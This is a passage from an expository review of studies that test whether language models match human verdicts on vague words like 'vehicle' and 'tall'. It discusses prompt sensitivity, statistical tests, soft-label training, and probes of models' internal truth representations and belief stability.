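They have an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the test is too weak to support it. The Llama model that answered "not covered" to every plain question would have passed the test if it had used only plain questions. A system that settles every dispute by an arbitrary fixed rule is also easy to build and would be perfectly consistent. Litigants may prefer such a system to a coin toss, and treating like cases alike has some value in a court, but the system's answers wouldn't show them what "landscaping" ordinarily means.

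### Rewording tests on newer models

None of the models in *Prompting from the bench* writes out its reasoning before answering, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), in which Dawson Petersen and two of the original team collected new human judgements on similar insurance scenarios and tested GPT-5. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's answers changed relatively little when the question was reworded, although the follow-up used fewer wordings than the original study. The answers still did not match people's judgements well.

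*Speaking of Language* (2026), a survey of related work, summarises these results similarly. The leading commercial models are less sensitive than small ones to how the question is framed, and they agree with people to some extent, but they can still give an implausible answer when they have to say "yes" or "no". So the dramatic inconsistency of the small models probably doesn't tell us much about current ones. Newer models could still consistently give answers that few people share.

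How much the wording matters also varies among the newest models. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* had the scenarios in expert-written legal questions rewritten as a calm and then a distressed member of the public might put them. The effect on three frontier models depended on both the model and the area of law, and at least one model was almost completely unaffected. Unlike swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", these rewrites can slightly change the case the model has to judge, because an upset tenant may leave out details a lawyer would include, or stress different ones.

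A model's answers can also be too consistent if the aim is to reflect how people use a word. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models with people on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable, a very vague legal standard. The models' typical answers were usually within the range of people's answers, but the models' answers often varied much less. Asking such a model the same question repeatedly therefore can't show how divided the public is. One alternative is to have the model answer in the role of a different person each time, as Kruse (2026) did with a survey about the word "vehicle".

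## Comparing models with the way people divide

A researcher can test whether a model's answers divide the way people's do by comparing the share of people who say "yes" to each item with the model's token probability, sampled frequency or stated estimate. If 67% of people say that a bicycle is a vehicle and the model's figure is 80%, the model is off by 13 percentage points on that item.

The insurance study compared GPT-4's probabilities with people's votes scenario by scenario. Legal scholars have tried something similar with a single word, "vehicle".

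### People's verdicts on 25 possible vehicles

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked Americans whether each of 25 things is a vehicle. These are some of the percentages who said "yes", as Engel and McAdams (2024) reproduce them in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*:

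| Object | "Yes" (%) | Object | "Yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97 | Canoe | 45 |
| Car | 95 | Skateboard | 32 |
| Airplane | 74 | Toy car | 30 |
| Bicycle | 67 | Drone | 19 |
| Wheelchair | 51 | Crutches | 5 |

Tobia also asked judges and law students, whose answers were very similar to everyone else's. All three groups were split roughly evenly over whether a canoe is a vehicle, so legal training doesn't seem to settle such cases. Tobia suggests there may be no clear fact about whether the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" includes canoes.

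About 70 people gave ordinary verdicts on vehicles, although later papers misleadingly describe this as a survey of 2,835 people. Tobia's largest experiment had 2,835 participants, but he divided them among ten words, including "furniture" and "weapon", and four methods. In three of the methods, people applied a dictionary definition or examples of usage to a made-up word. The percentages that Engel and McAdams reproduce are all multiples of 1/73, which suggests that they come from 73 people.

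The standard error at an even split is about 6 percentage points with 73 people, but would be about 1 with 2,835. A model that gave the true share for every object would still miss the measured shares by about 3 points on average.

### Getting a distribution out of GPT

Engel and McAdams tried to reproduce these percentages with GPT-3.5 Turbo, asking about each object 100 times at a temperature of 1. They chose it over the more accurate GPT-4 because they worried that GPT-4 would give the most popular answer too consistently and hide the minority view. They tried four prompts. The last column gives the result of a statistical test for a difference between the model's answers and people's, where a small *p* is evidence of a difference.

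| What the model had to do | Result | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" or "no" | The same verdict in all 100 runs for 14 of the 25 objects | 0.0054 |
| Define "vehicle", then answer "yes" or "no" | "Yes" in all 100 runs for 12 objects | 0.0018 |
| Estimate the percentage of people who said "yes" | An average fairly close to 50% for almost every object | 0.0019 |
| Estimate the share using one of seven phrases, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all" | Much closer to people, but too high for toy cars, drones and roller skates | 0.2798 |

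With the plain question, GPT-3.5 Turbo classified wheelchairs, toy cars and drones as vehicles in more than 85% of runs, while only 51%, 30% and 19% of people did so, respectively. The model's answers therefore varied too little, even though Engel and McAdams had chosen it for the variety of its answers.

The model's individual estimates ranged from 0 to 100, so the averages near 50% in the third row, for trucks and crutches alike, don't mean that it took people to be evenly split. Engel and McAdams suggest that the phrases worked better because language models handle words better than numbers. But "few" and "many" are vague too, and a researcher has to decide what percentage each one stands for before comparing the answers with a survey.

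In *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, Kruse (2026) tried to use GPT-4o to simulate the people who took the survey. He generated 2,835 imaginary respondents with ten characteristics, such as age, education and whether they owned a vehicle, and sorted them into groups of 25 similar people. GPT-4o received a description of each group's most common traits and chose one of seven phrases for the share of the group who would say "yes". Kruse repeated this 50 times. The prompt also included a hint that people don't always pay attention in online surveys.

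GPT-4o estimated a share, as in Engel and McAdams's best prompt, but did so separately for more than a hundred groups. It never answered as one person, so the method is less like a simulated survey than it sounds. Kruse reports no statistically significant difference from the human data (*p* = 0.915).

### What the statistical test could miss

Both papers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which here compares two lists of 25 percentages, one from people and one from the model. For any percentage *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the fraction of objects with a "yes" rate of *x* or lower. The test looks for the largest gap between the two lists:

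D = max |*F*(*x*) for people − *F*(*x*) for the model|, over all values of *x*.

The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both lists came from the same distribution. A high *p* therefore means only that the test didn't find a difference, as Engel and McAdams say about their own result.

With only 25 objects, the test misses large differences. It gives a significant result at the usual 5% level only if D is at least 0.40, and Kruse's *p* of 0.915 corresponds to a D of 0.16. If a model's estimates were each 20 points above the human percentages, up to a maximum of 100%, it would estimate that 65% of people call a canoe a vehicle, 50% a toy car and 25% a pair of crutches. D would be 0.36 and *p* about 0.08, so the model would pass.

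The test also ignores which percentage belongs to which object. A model could swap the figures for trucks and crutches, so that 5% of people supposedly call a truck a vehicle and 97% call crutches one. If its other figures were right, the two lists would contain the same numbers, D would be 0 and *p* would be 1.

Kruse's chart is better evidence, because it shows the model's figure next to people's for each object, and the two are close for nearly all of them. The average gap per object would have summarised this closeness much better than the test did. It is 16 points for the model that adds 20 to everything, and about 3 for a model whose figures are the true shares.

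Engel and McAdams tried four prompts and kept the one that fitted these 25 objects best, so its fit on them overstates how well it would do on other cases. A fairer test would use that prompt, unchanged, on the nine other words for which Tobia collected verdicts.

The models may also have learned the survey's results, which were published in 2020. When Engel and McAdams asked the model for an estimate, they told it that 2,835 people had taken part, which could help it identify the study. Kruse replies that if GPT had been reproducing published results, Engel and McAdams should have got a closer match than he did, since they asked for the overall shares directly. But they used an older model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. A new survey whose results were unpublished when the model was trained would be a much better check.

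Kruse also argues that a model only has to be better than the intuition, dictionaries and usage data that judges rely on now. That standard is lower than it may seem, because Tobia found that verdicts based on dictionaries or usage data differed from ordinary ones 20–35% of the time on average, and 80–100% of the time for the hardest objects. For instance, most people who saw only usage data judged that an airplane wasn't a vehicle.

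### Stated proportions and repeated verdicts

Ni and colleagues compared models with people item by item on a much larger scale. They used five datasets. One contained posts that annotators had judged for hate speech, three covered positive, negative and ambiguous emotion in comments, and one contained chatbot replies that annotators had compared for helpfulness. From each dataset, the researchers took 1,000 random items and 200 on which people were closely divided, with the smaller side getting between a third and half of the votes.

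The researchers tested 60 set-ups, combining five model sizes (8 to 671 billion parameters), three kinds of reasoning, two ways of getting a distribution, and prompts with or without five example items. To get a distribution, they either had the model estimate the proportion of annotators who would say "yes", or had it predict the most likely human label ten times and counted how often each label came up.

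The stated proportions had a smaller average gap from people's judgements than the repeated labels did in 92.5% of comparisons on random items and 98.3% on divided items. They were also a better guide to which random items divided people most, with a higher variance correlation in 95% of comparisons. The repeated labels usually predicted the majority verdict better, with the stated proportions ahead in only 28% of comparisons.

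This is good evidence for asking about proportions, but the comparison was not quite fair because the two methods used different questions. If 60% of people would call a post hateful, a model asked for the most likely human label should answer "hateful" ten times out of ten. The researchers would then record a share of 100%, which is 40 points too high, even though the model made no mistake. The result therefore doesn't show how well a model's verdicts would match people's if it were asked to judge each post itself.

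Asking a model to state proportions doesn't always work either, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's scattered percentages show. Ni and colleagues included the annotators' guidelines in their prompts and told the models to consider why people might disagree, which probably helped.

### Reasoning about items that divide people

The three kinds of reasoning came from two kinds of model. Conventional chat models either answered immediately or first reasoned step by step. Reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family wrote much longer reasoning. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Ni and colleagues paired each reasoning model with a conventional one built on the same base model.

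On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models had the smaller average gap in only 18% of comparisons. On random items, they did better in 62% of comparisons on the average gap but only 40% on variance correlation. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the conventional models' average gap in 70% of comparisons on divided items and 72% on random ones, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with a single right answer makes models worse at recognising when several answers are defensible.

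The differences were smaller than the win rates suggest. These are the average gaps on divided items over all five datasets, as proportions:

| Kind of answer | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, immediate answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Conventional model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning model | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Without examples, the reasoning models did slightly better on average than conventional models that answered immediately. They were most clearly worse than conventional models that reasoned step by step. Forcing the reasoning models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference.

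None of these scores is good. Between a third and two-thirds of people said "yes" to each divided item, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.17, and its average gap would be smaller than any in the table. A model can therefore get a low gap on divided items by answering near 50% whatever the item. The low gap is weak evidence that the model tracks how people divide unless it also gives high or low figures for the items on which people agree.

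Some of the divided items may not have been very divisive either. If 80% of people would give the same answer to an item, five annotators will still split three to two about a quarter of the time. A model that correctly said 80% would be marked as at least 20 points off. Ni and colleagues required at least two dissenting votes to exclude careless mistakes, but this doesn't exclude splits that arise by chance.

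To see why the reasoning models did worse, the researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guideline, as though everyone would apply it the same way, while V3's took account of people with different backgrounds. The prompt included instructions to do both. This fits the explanation about training, if the written reasoning reflects how the models reached their predictions.

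Larger models matched people better, but size improved their predictions of the majority verdict more than their predictions of how people divide. The models date from around the start of 2025, so their errors are a poor guide to how large the errors of current frontier models are.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how much models' verdicts vary across prompts on texts where human coders agreed and on texts where they disagreed. For most of the open models it covers, including ones from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, verdicts varied more on the texts that divided people. Mistral's varied more on the texts where people agreed. Sensitivity to wording therefore isn't always just a defect, since in many models it is greatest where people also hesitate or disagree. But this doesn't show that a model's verdicts split in the same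 proportions as people's, or even that they favour the same side.

### Training on the votes

Models might match the way people divide better if developers trained them on the share of people who chose each label. Developers usually keep only the majority label for each item. If 60 out of 100 people call a man tall, they label him "tall" and discard the other 40 votes. Soft-label training uses the 60/40 split as the target instead.

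The difference shows in the quantity that training tries to minimise. Let *p* be the share of people who say "tall" and *q* the model's probability for "tall". The usual loss is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

Training on the majority label sets *p* to 1, which pushes the model towards certainty because the loss is then lowest at *q* = 1. If *p* is instead the actual share, 0.6, the loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6.

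In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training on three datasets: ChaosNLI, a set of texts that people had rated for politeness, and a set of photographs, many of them hard to classify. They trained small classifiers on top of existing models that turn a text or picture into numbers. They measured how far the classifiers' predictions were from people's answers using KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and grows very large if a classifier gives almost no probability to an answer that people chose.

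| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority → soft labels (%) | KL divergence, majority → soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8 → 55.3 | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0 → 52.0 | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| Photographs | 50 | 78.5 → 78.1 | 0.596 → 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the classifiers closer to people on all three datasets without a significant loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues report an average improvement in KL divergence of 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. The improvement was 13% on ChaosNLI and 16% on politeness, so the average is about 20%. The classifiers' uncertainty also followed people's more closely, though the correlation on ChaosNLI was still only 0.28, up from 0.13.

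Part of the benefit in such studies can come from correcting bad labels, since new votes sometimes show that the old label was wrong. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated this effect from the effect of soft labels. The researchers had 480 people judge images of handwritten digits and artificial images made by blending two digits. For each image, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained small networks on the old labels, the new majority labels or the new soft labels.

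For the blended digits, the new majority label differed from the old label on about a third of the images. On images that people agreed about, correcting the label raised the accuracy of one network, LeNet, by 14.8 percentage points, and soft labels added another 4.0. If a study had compared only the old labels with soft ones, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from soft labels.

Soft labels helped most clearly on images that people disagreed about. For ordinary handwritten digits of this kind, LeNet's KL divergence from people's judgements was 0.67 with soft labels, compared with 1.66 with the new majority labels. Soft labels made hardly any difference on images that people agreed about, as one would expect when everyone votes for the same label.

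Ni and colleagues also trained two small language models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa-V3, to predict the share of people who said "yes". When trained on thousands of labelled examples, the small models often beat the best of the much larger ones. On random posts judged for hate speech, DeBERTa-V3 had an average gap of 0.115, compared with 0.135 for the best large model.

Testing a model only on items that divide people can make it look better than it is. On chatbot replies that divided people, ModernBERT's average gap was 0.094, about half that of the best large model. But on random replies its variance correlation was 0.003, so it could not tell which replies would divide people. It could have got its good score by giving figures near 50% for everything.

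### What the votes cost

The objection to soft labels is that they are expensive to collect. ChaosNLI's 3,113 items took about 311,000 votes, where ordinary labelling might need one vote per item. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that such data are scarce and usually more expensive, but note that the politeness classifiers improved with fewer than seven votes per item. Pavlovic and colleagues used about six per image and conclude that the 50 used in an earlier study weren't necessary. Neither study compared few votes with many on the same items, so we know that six can help but not how much more 50 would help.

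Averaging the loss above over 100 separate votes on an item gives the same result as using the vote shares once. A developer with a budget for 10,000 votes can therefore collect one vote on each of 10,000 items, instead of many votes on fewer items. A single vote shows little about how people divide on that item, but the target is still right on average. Training suffers when several votes are replaced with their majority.

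Testing a model still takes many votes per item. Estimates from only a few votes also understate disagreement. With five votes per item, the measured variance *p*(1 − *p*) is on average a fifth lower than the true variance. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with the corresponding bias in entropy.

Labels from another model would be cheaper still, but they did badly in Pavlovic and colleagues' tests. The blended digits came with labels sampled from a model's probabilities. Networks learned these labels easily, but their confidence had almost no relation to how unsure people were. In one network the correlation was −0.10, compared with −0.72 after training on people's soft labels. A strong negative correlation means that the network was less confident when people were less sure. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that this result applies to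 one way of making labels. Their networks were also tiny, and people are unsure whether a scrawl is a 1 or a 7 because it is hard to read, not because the meaning of "seven" is vague.

### Whose verdicts to match

When groups of people judge differently, a model that matches one group will differ from the others. Tobia's ordinary respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and were about 37 years old on average, while the judges averaged 59. The two groups gave similar verdicts, which suggests that the choice of group matters little for "vehicle". It could matter much more for "old", on which Italian and Canadian students' thresholds differed by 18 years, or for "hateful".

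One solution is to predict a separate distribution for each group. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes one that accounts for people's social characteristics. Somebody still has to decide which groups to include and how much to weight each one.

In *The Corpus and the Critics*, the legal scholars Lee and Mouritsen (2021) object to treating Tobia's results as the truth about what "vehicle" means. Engel and McAdams agree that a survey is only an indirect measure of how people understand a word, but still consider this one the best evidence available. Even if it is, whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle in the ordinary sense depends on what share of respondents must call it one. Tobia discusses cut-offs of 50% and 75%, and the bicycle, at 67%, meets only the first.

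Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that even if a model could predict people's verdicts very accurately, that would not by itself justify judges in relying on it. They argue that deciding what a law requires involves values, and that letting a simulated public decide would not make the decision democratic. One of their examples is a baby stroller, which fits a dictionary definition of "vehicle" as a means of carrying something, though few people would call it one when reading a sign in a park.

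This is a strong objection to using the shares to decide cases, but it doesn't make them a bad target for a model meant to predict how people use a word. It does show that the survey question must match what the shares are used for. Tobia asked whether things were vehicles without mentioning a park, so 67% is not the share of people who think Hart's rule bans bicycles.

Engel and McAdams varied the rule when they questioned GPT-3.5 Turbo. A bicycle scored 82% when the rule increased the punishment for violent crimes committed with a vehicle, and 70% when it banned driving under the influence of drugs or alcohol. They had no human verdicts for these rules, so their study can't show whether people's judgements would shift in the same way.

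### How much of the disagreement is vagueness

About 5% of each of Tobia's groups denied that cars and buses are vehicles, and some people denied that a vehicle is a vehicle. The most likely reason is carelessness. If 11% of people answered at random, about 5.5% would say that a car isn't a vehicle and another 5.5% would say that crutches are, which is what the survey found. But random answers would hardly affect the borderline cases. Removing those people would only lower the share who call a canoe a vehicle from 45.2% to about 44.6%, so carelessness can't explain why people split over it.

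Some people may have understood the question differently from others. Two people could agree that an airplane is technically a vehicle but not a prototypical one, and still give different answers to the plain question. Tobia had 82 other people rate whether each of ten of the objects was "technically" a vehicle and whether it was a "prototypical" one. The share of people who said "yes" to the plain question had a correlation of 0.99 with the technical ratings and 0.72 with the prototypical ones. Most people therefore seem to have taken the question in the technical sense, although the evidence is limited because there were only ten objects and several were obvious vehicles.

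Others may have disagreed because they pictured different things. For example, a "drone" can be a toy or a military aircraft. A more precise description would remove that disagreement, but people would still disagree about the canoe, since they already know what a canoe is.

Disagreement about hate speech is harder to analyse because people also differ in their values. The features of a text reveal little about why people disagree, either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tests six features, including hedging and conditional language, as predictors of disagreement between human coders. Only length had a statistically significant effect, and coders disagreed more about longer texts. The paper conjectures that predicting disagreement requires attention to where each task draws the boundaries of its categories and how they apply to the particular text. If that is right,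 a general-purpose detector of ambiguous wording will miss many borderline cases, such as "Is a canoe a vehicle?", where the wording is clear but the boundary of the category is not.

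## Whether the answers express stable beliefs

If a model calls a man tall in 60% of its runs, and 60% of people also call him tall, we still don't know what produces each of the model's answers. The model may have a standard of tallness and apply it inconsistently, or it may have no standard and reproduce the mix of answers in its training data. Researchers can partly distinguish these possibilities by asking about several men in one conversation, changing the context, and examining the model's internal states.

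### Four explanations of a changing verdict

Suppose a model's "yes" answers follow the curve from the graded tests, with a threshold of 178 cm and a spread of 4 cm. At least four processes could make its answers vary.

- *A fixed threshold with noise.* The model always applies a threshold of 178 cm, but a separate random error affects each answer.
- *A redrawn threshold.* Each conversation gets its own threshold from a range of acceptable ones, and every answer in that conversation uses it.
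- *A contextual threshold.* The comparison class and the conversation so far set the threshold, so it moves when there is a good reason for it to move.
- *A response to wording.* The model has no threshold, and features of the question make "yes" or "no" more likely.

Repeating one question in separate conversations doesn't show whether a model's threshold is fixed or redrawn. In either case, the model says that a man of 180 cm is tall 69% of the time, so two answers differ 43% of the time. If the threshold depended only on context, the answer would be the same every time, because the context is identical.

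Asking about two men in the same conversation is more informative. These are the approximate percentages of conversations in which each pair of verdicts should occur:

| Verdicts on men of 179 and 180 cm | Fixed threshold, separate errors | One threshold per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Both tall | 41 | 60 |
| Only the man of 180 cm tall | 28 | 9 |
| Only the man of 179 cm tall | 19 | 0 |
| Neither tall | 12 | 31 |

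A model whose threshold for "tall" stays fixed through a conversation would never say that a man of 179 cm is tall and a man of 180 cm is not. If its errors on the two answers were independent, it would say this almost one time in five. Each man's rate of "yes" answers is the same in both cases, so no number of single questions would reveal the difference.

Changing the context distinguishes between the other explanations. The change can be relevant, such as asking whether the man is tall for a basketball player, or irrelevant, such as adding a sentence about the weather.

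| Explanation | Relevant change | Irrelevant change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold with noise | No shift | No shift |
| Redrawn threshold | Shift if the range of acceptable thresholds changes | No shift |
| Contextual threshold | Shift in the sensible direction | No shift |
| Response to wording | Unpredictable | Shift, possibly even for clear cases |

A real model may combine several of these. It could follow the comparison class sensibly and still lean towards "yes", for example.

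### Where a model could keep a threshold

A person can settle on a threshold for tallness without mentioning it, but a threshold that a language model chooses for one conversation has to leave a trace in the text, either in written reasoning or in earlier answers. This is because the model's next-token probabilities depend only on its weights and the text so far, apart from tiny numerical errors. If the model answers in single words, its first answer is the only trace in the text when it gives its second.

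This allows a sharper test. If a model behaves as if it had drawn a threshold, its answer for the man of 179 cm should change its later answers by the right amount. After a "yes", it must also answer "yes" for 180 cm. After a "no", the chance of a "yes" for 180 cm should fall from 69% to 23%, because a "yes" would then require the threshold to lie in the one centimetre between the two heights. For a man of 170 cm, a "yes" at 179 cm should raise the chance of a "yes" only from 2% to 4%. A model that copied its last answer would never say "yes" to 180 cm after a "no" to 179 cm, and would always say "yes" to 170 cm after a "yes" to 179 cm.

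*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* measures how much a model's written reasoning affects the probability it states afterwards. The researchers had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about uncertain cases, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, without asking for a number. They collected several pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest arose after the reasoning had ended.

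If verdicts on "tall" behaved similarly, the truth would lie midway between a redrawn threshold and separate errors. Let ρ be the share of the variance that two answers have in common because they follow the same reasoning. For a man exactly at the average threshold, and with normally distributed errors, the chance that the two verdicts differ is

arccos(ρ) / π.

The probability that two verdicts differ is one half when ρ is 0, one third when ρ is 0.5, and zero when ρ is 1. Researchers could therefore estimate ρ by duplicating a model's reasoning, asking for a verdict after each duplicate, and counting how often the verdicts differ. The model would give each verdict without seeing the other, so it could not copy its earlier answer.

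### One number behind many answers

The same researchers asked more broadly whether a single hidden degree of belief could explain a model's answers to very different prompts. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts, giving a probability or a rating for some and a decision for others.

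The researchers assumed that each case had one number *z* between 0 and 1, and that a higher *z* made a "yes" decision more likely:

log-odds of "yes" to prompt *j* = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × log-odds of *z*.

The log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). For each prompt, α sets the threshold and β sets how abruptly the model switches. The researchers estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

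This worked well for the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, for which the single number explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in held-out answers. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. The strongest models also came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a definite value of *z*, while weaker ones became only slightly more likely to answer "yes" as *z* rose.

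Rewording the prompt affected the weaker models' thresholds. One prompt told the model to act if the probability was above one third. Another described a bet that would win two points or lose one, which calls for the same decision. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to bet than to act under the first prompt, while the strongest model showed hardly any difference. A weaker model may have a consistent view of which cases are more likely but convert it into verdicts differently for each wording. The list of four explanations leaves out this intermediate possibility.

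All these questions had answers, though. A patient, for example, either has kidney disease or doesn't. Several of the prompts can't be used for a man who is borderline tall, because there is no agreed rule for deciding who wins a bet on whether he is tall. Researchers could replace it with a bet on what most people would say, but then they would be measuring the model's belief about what people say.

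### Looking for truth inside a model

Another approach examines the model's internal state instead of its answers. As a model processes a sentence, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it updates at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the sentence from these numbers.

To build a truth probe, a researcher collects statements that she knows to be true or false, records the activations for each, and finds weights **w** and a constant *b* for the score

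score(**z**) = **w** · **z** + *b*,

where **z** is the list of activations. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "not true". The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's boundary is where the score is zero. One easy way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

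High accuracy doesn't prove that the probe has found truth. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), the property that models encode is consistency with the majority of examples in their training data. "Paris is in France" is both true and consistent with most examples. But for "a man of 180 cm is tall", a probe might pick up how writers usually describe such men, which an epistemicist would distinguish sharply from whether such men are tall.

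A similar problem appeared with negation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier tests of a probe trained only on statements such as "penguins can fly". Its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% when they added sentences such as "penguins cannot fly". The probe had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

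### Moving the boundary

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 16 open models to separate true statements from all others. They then relabelled as true some statements that are neither true nor false, and trained the probes again. The models and their activations stayed the same, so only the probes' boundaries could move.

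A toy example shows why the direction depends on how "neither" statements are labelled. Suppose activations consisted of two numbers, with equal numbers of true statements near (2, 0), false ones near (−2, 0) and "neither" ones near (0, 2). The direction from the average of the other statements to the average true statement is (3, −1). Relabelling the "neither" statements as true changes the direction to (3, 1), a turn of about 37 degrees. Statements close to the old boundary may then fall on the other side.

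Some of the study's "neither" statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and others were about familiar fiction, such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean. Relabelling the invented statements changed up to 40% of the probe's truth judgements in the hardest domain, word definitions, while relabelling the fictional ones never changed more than 8.2%.

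Part of the 40% may come from the mix of statements in the data. The set of word definitions contained about 3,500 invented statements and only 2,500 true ones, so after relabelling, most of the "true" statements were nonsense. This imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the fictional statements in that domain were almost as numerous as the true ones and had much less effect. But the large figure may not be robust. In a revised version of the study, with 21 models and more closely matched statements, the median share of the probe's "true" judgements that changed was below 8% in every domain.

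In the revised version, the models' own answers were much less stable than the probes. In a corresponding behavioural test, when models treated invented statements as true, they withdrew about half of their "true" verdicts on cities and half to two thirds of those on word definitions. A stable boundary inside a model therefore doesn't guarantee stable answers.

The revised version also has some bearing on vagueness. Among the withdrawn statements, Dies and colleagues found a recurring group that described loose or graded relationships, such as "A violin is a string", in 12 of the 21 models. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and rare words and technical terms were at least as common, so it is only weak evidence that borderline cases are less stable than clear ones.

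### Relevant and irrelevant context inside the model

Probes can also test whether a model responds to relevant context and ignores irrelevant context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put a premise such as "December is during the winter for New York" before a claim that depended on it, such as that New York's days are shortest in December. They measured how much the premise changed the probe's probability for the claim. Then they replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, neither of which should have affected the probability.

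A useful measure is the size of irrelevant text's effect on a probe divided by the size of relevant text's effect. A probe that responded perfectly to context would score 0. In Llama2-7b, probes trained on claims without premises scored roughly 0.7 to 1.2, so irrelevant text changed their outputs about as much as relevant text did. Probes trained with premises present did better, at 0.4 to 0.7. The ratios were not consistently lower in the larger Llama2-13b.

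What these probes measured was only partly coherent, but the direction they found has some influence on the model's processing. When the researchers moved a premise's activations backwards along this direction, the probability of a claim that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that four newer models of 3 to 12 billion parameters discriminated somewhat more between passages. They compared the direction from false to true with and without an accompanying passage. Relevant passages generally changed the direction's angle or length more than irrelevant ones did, and passages that contradicted what the model had learned changed the angle more than passages that agreed with it. These models are fairly small, and a larger change isn't necessarily a more sensible response to the passage.

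The same ratio would work for "tall" without any probe. Suppose mentioning basketball moved a model's threshold from 178 to 195 cm, and mentioning the weather moved it by 1 cm. The ratio of the second shift to the first would be 1/17, or about 0.06, which would be good evidence that the threshold depends on context. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the model was responding to wording.

### How well a belief survives other beliefs

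A probe's score for an isolated statement doesn't show whether the model would still support that statement after considering other claims. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) proposes a measure of this, adapted from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's view that a belief should stay sufficiently probable given anything else the believer doesn't reject.

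For a belief P, graded belief stability is

γ(P) = the share of other statements *x*, among those the model doesn't disbelieve, for which Pr(P | *x*) stays above the threshold for belief.

The researchers used a probe with three outcomes, counting "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended judgement. To estimate Pr(P | *x*), they fed the model the sentence "Given *x*, P" and applied a second probe. If there were 100 other statements that the model didn't disbelieve, and the estimated probability of P stayed above the threshold given 88 of them, γ would be 0.88.

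The researchers tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released between February 2024 and March 2025. The median of the models' average stabilities was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for word definitions. Cities had the highest median stability in 11 of the 12 models.

Stability was partly distinct from confidence. The probe's probability for a statement typically accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability, and the same statements tended to be unusually fragile across models. But the absolute scores depend heavily on the method. Another method of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked statements similarly but pushed most scores towards 1, so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that a quarter of a model's beliefs about words are unstable.

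The researchers then checked whether stability predicted behaviour. They paired beliefs that the probe had given similar probabilities but different stabilities, asked the model for a verdict on each, and challenged it three times. After each challenge they recorded how far the probability of the original verdict had moved, in either direction.

Less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. This tendency was consistent but small, typically between 1 and 3 percentage points per challenge, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations. The 36 results aren't independent, because the same models and statements appear repeatedly. Since the measure counts movement in both directions, it doesn't show that the less stable beliefs were easier to overturn.

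### What a version with borderline cases would need

Nearly all of these statements are factual. Even the word definitions mostly have right answers, and the "neither" statements, such as "Dostab is a scencer", contain made-up words about which a model has no information. Uncertainty about whether a man of 180 cm is tall is a different state, because the model has all the information it needs about him. A probe trained on statements with made-up words may therefore not detect it.

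A proper test would specify each man's height and comparison class, and would use human votes across the whole series instead of true-or-false labels. One could train the probe only on clear cases and see whether its scores rise smoothly through the borderline region. The test would also need separate labels for "neither true nor false" and "I don't know".

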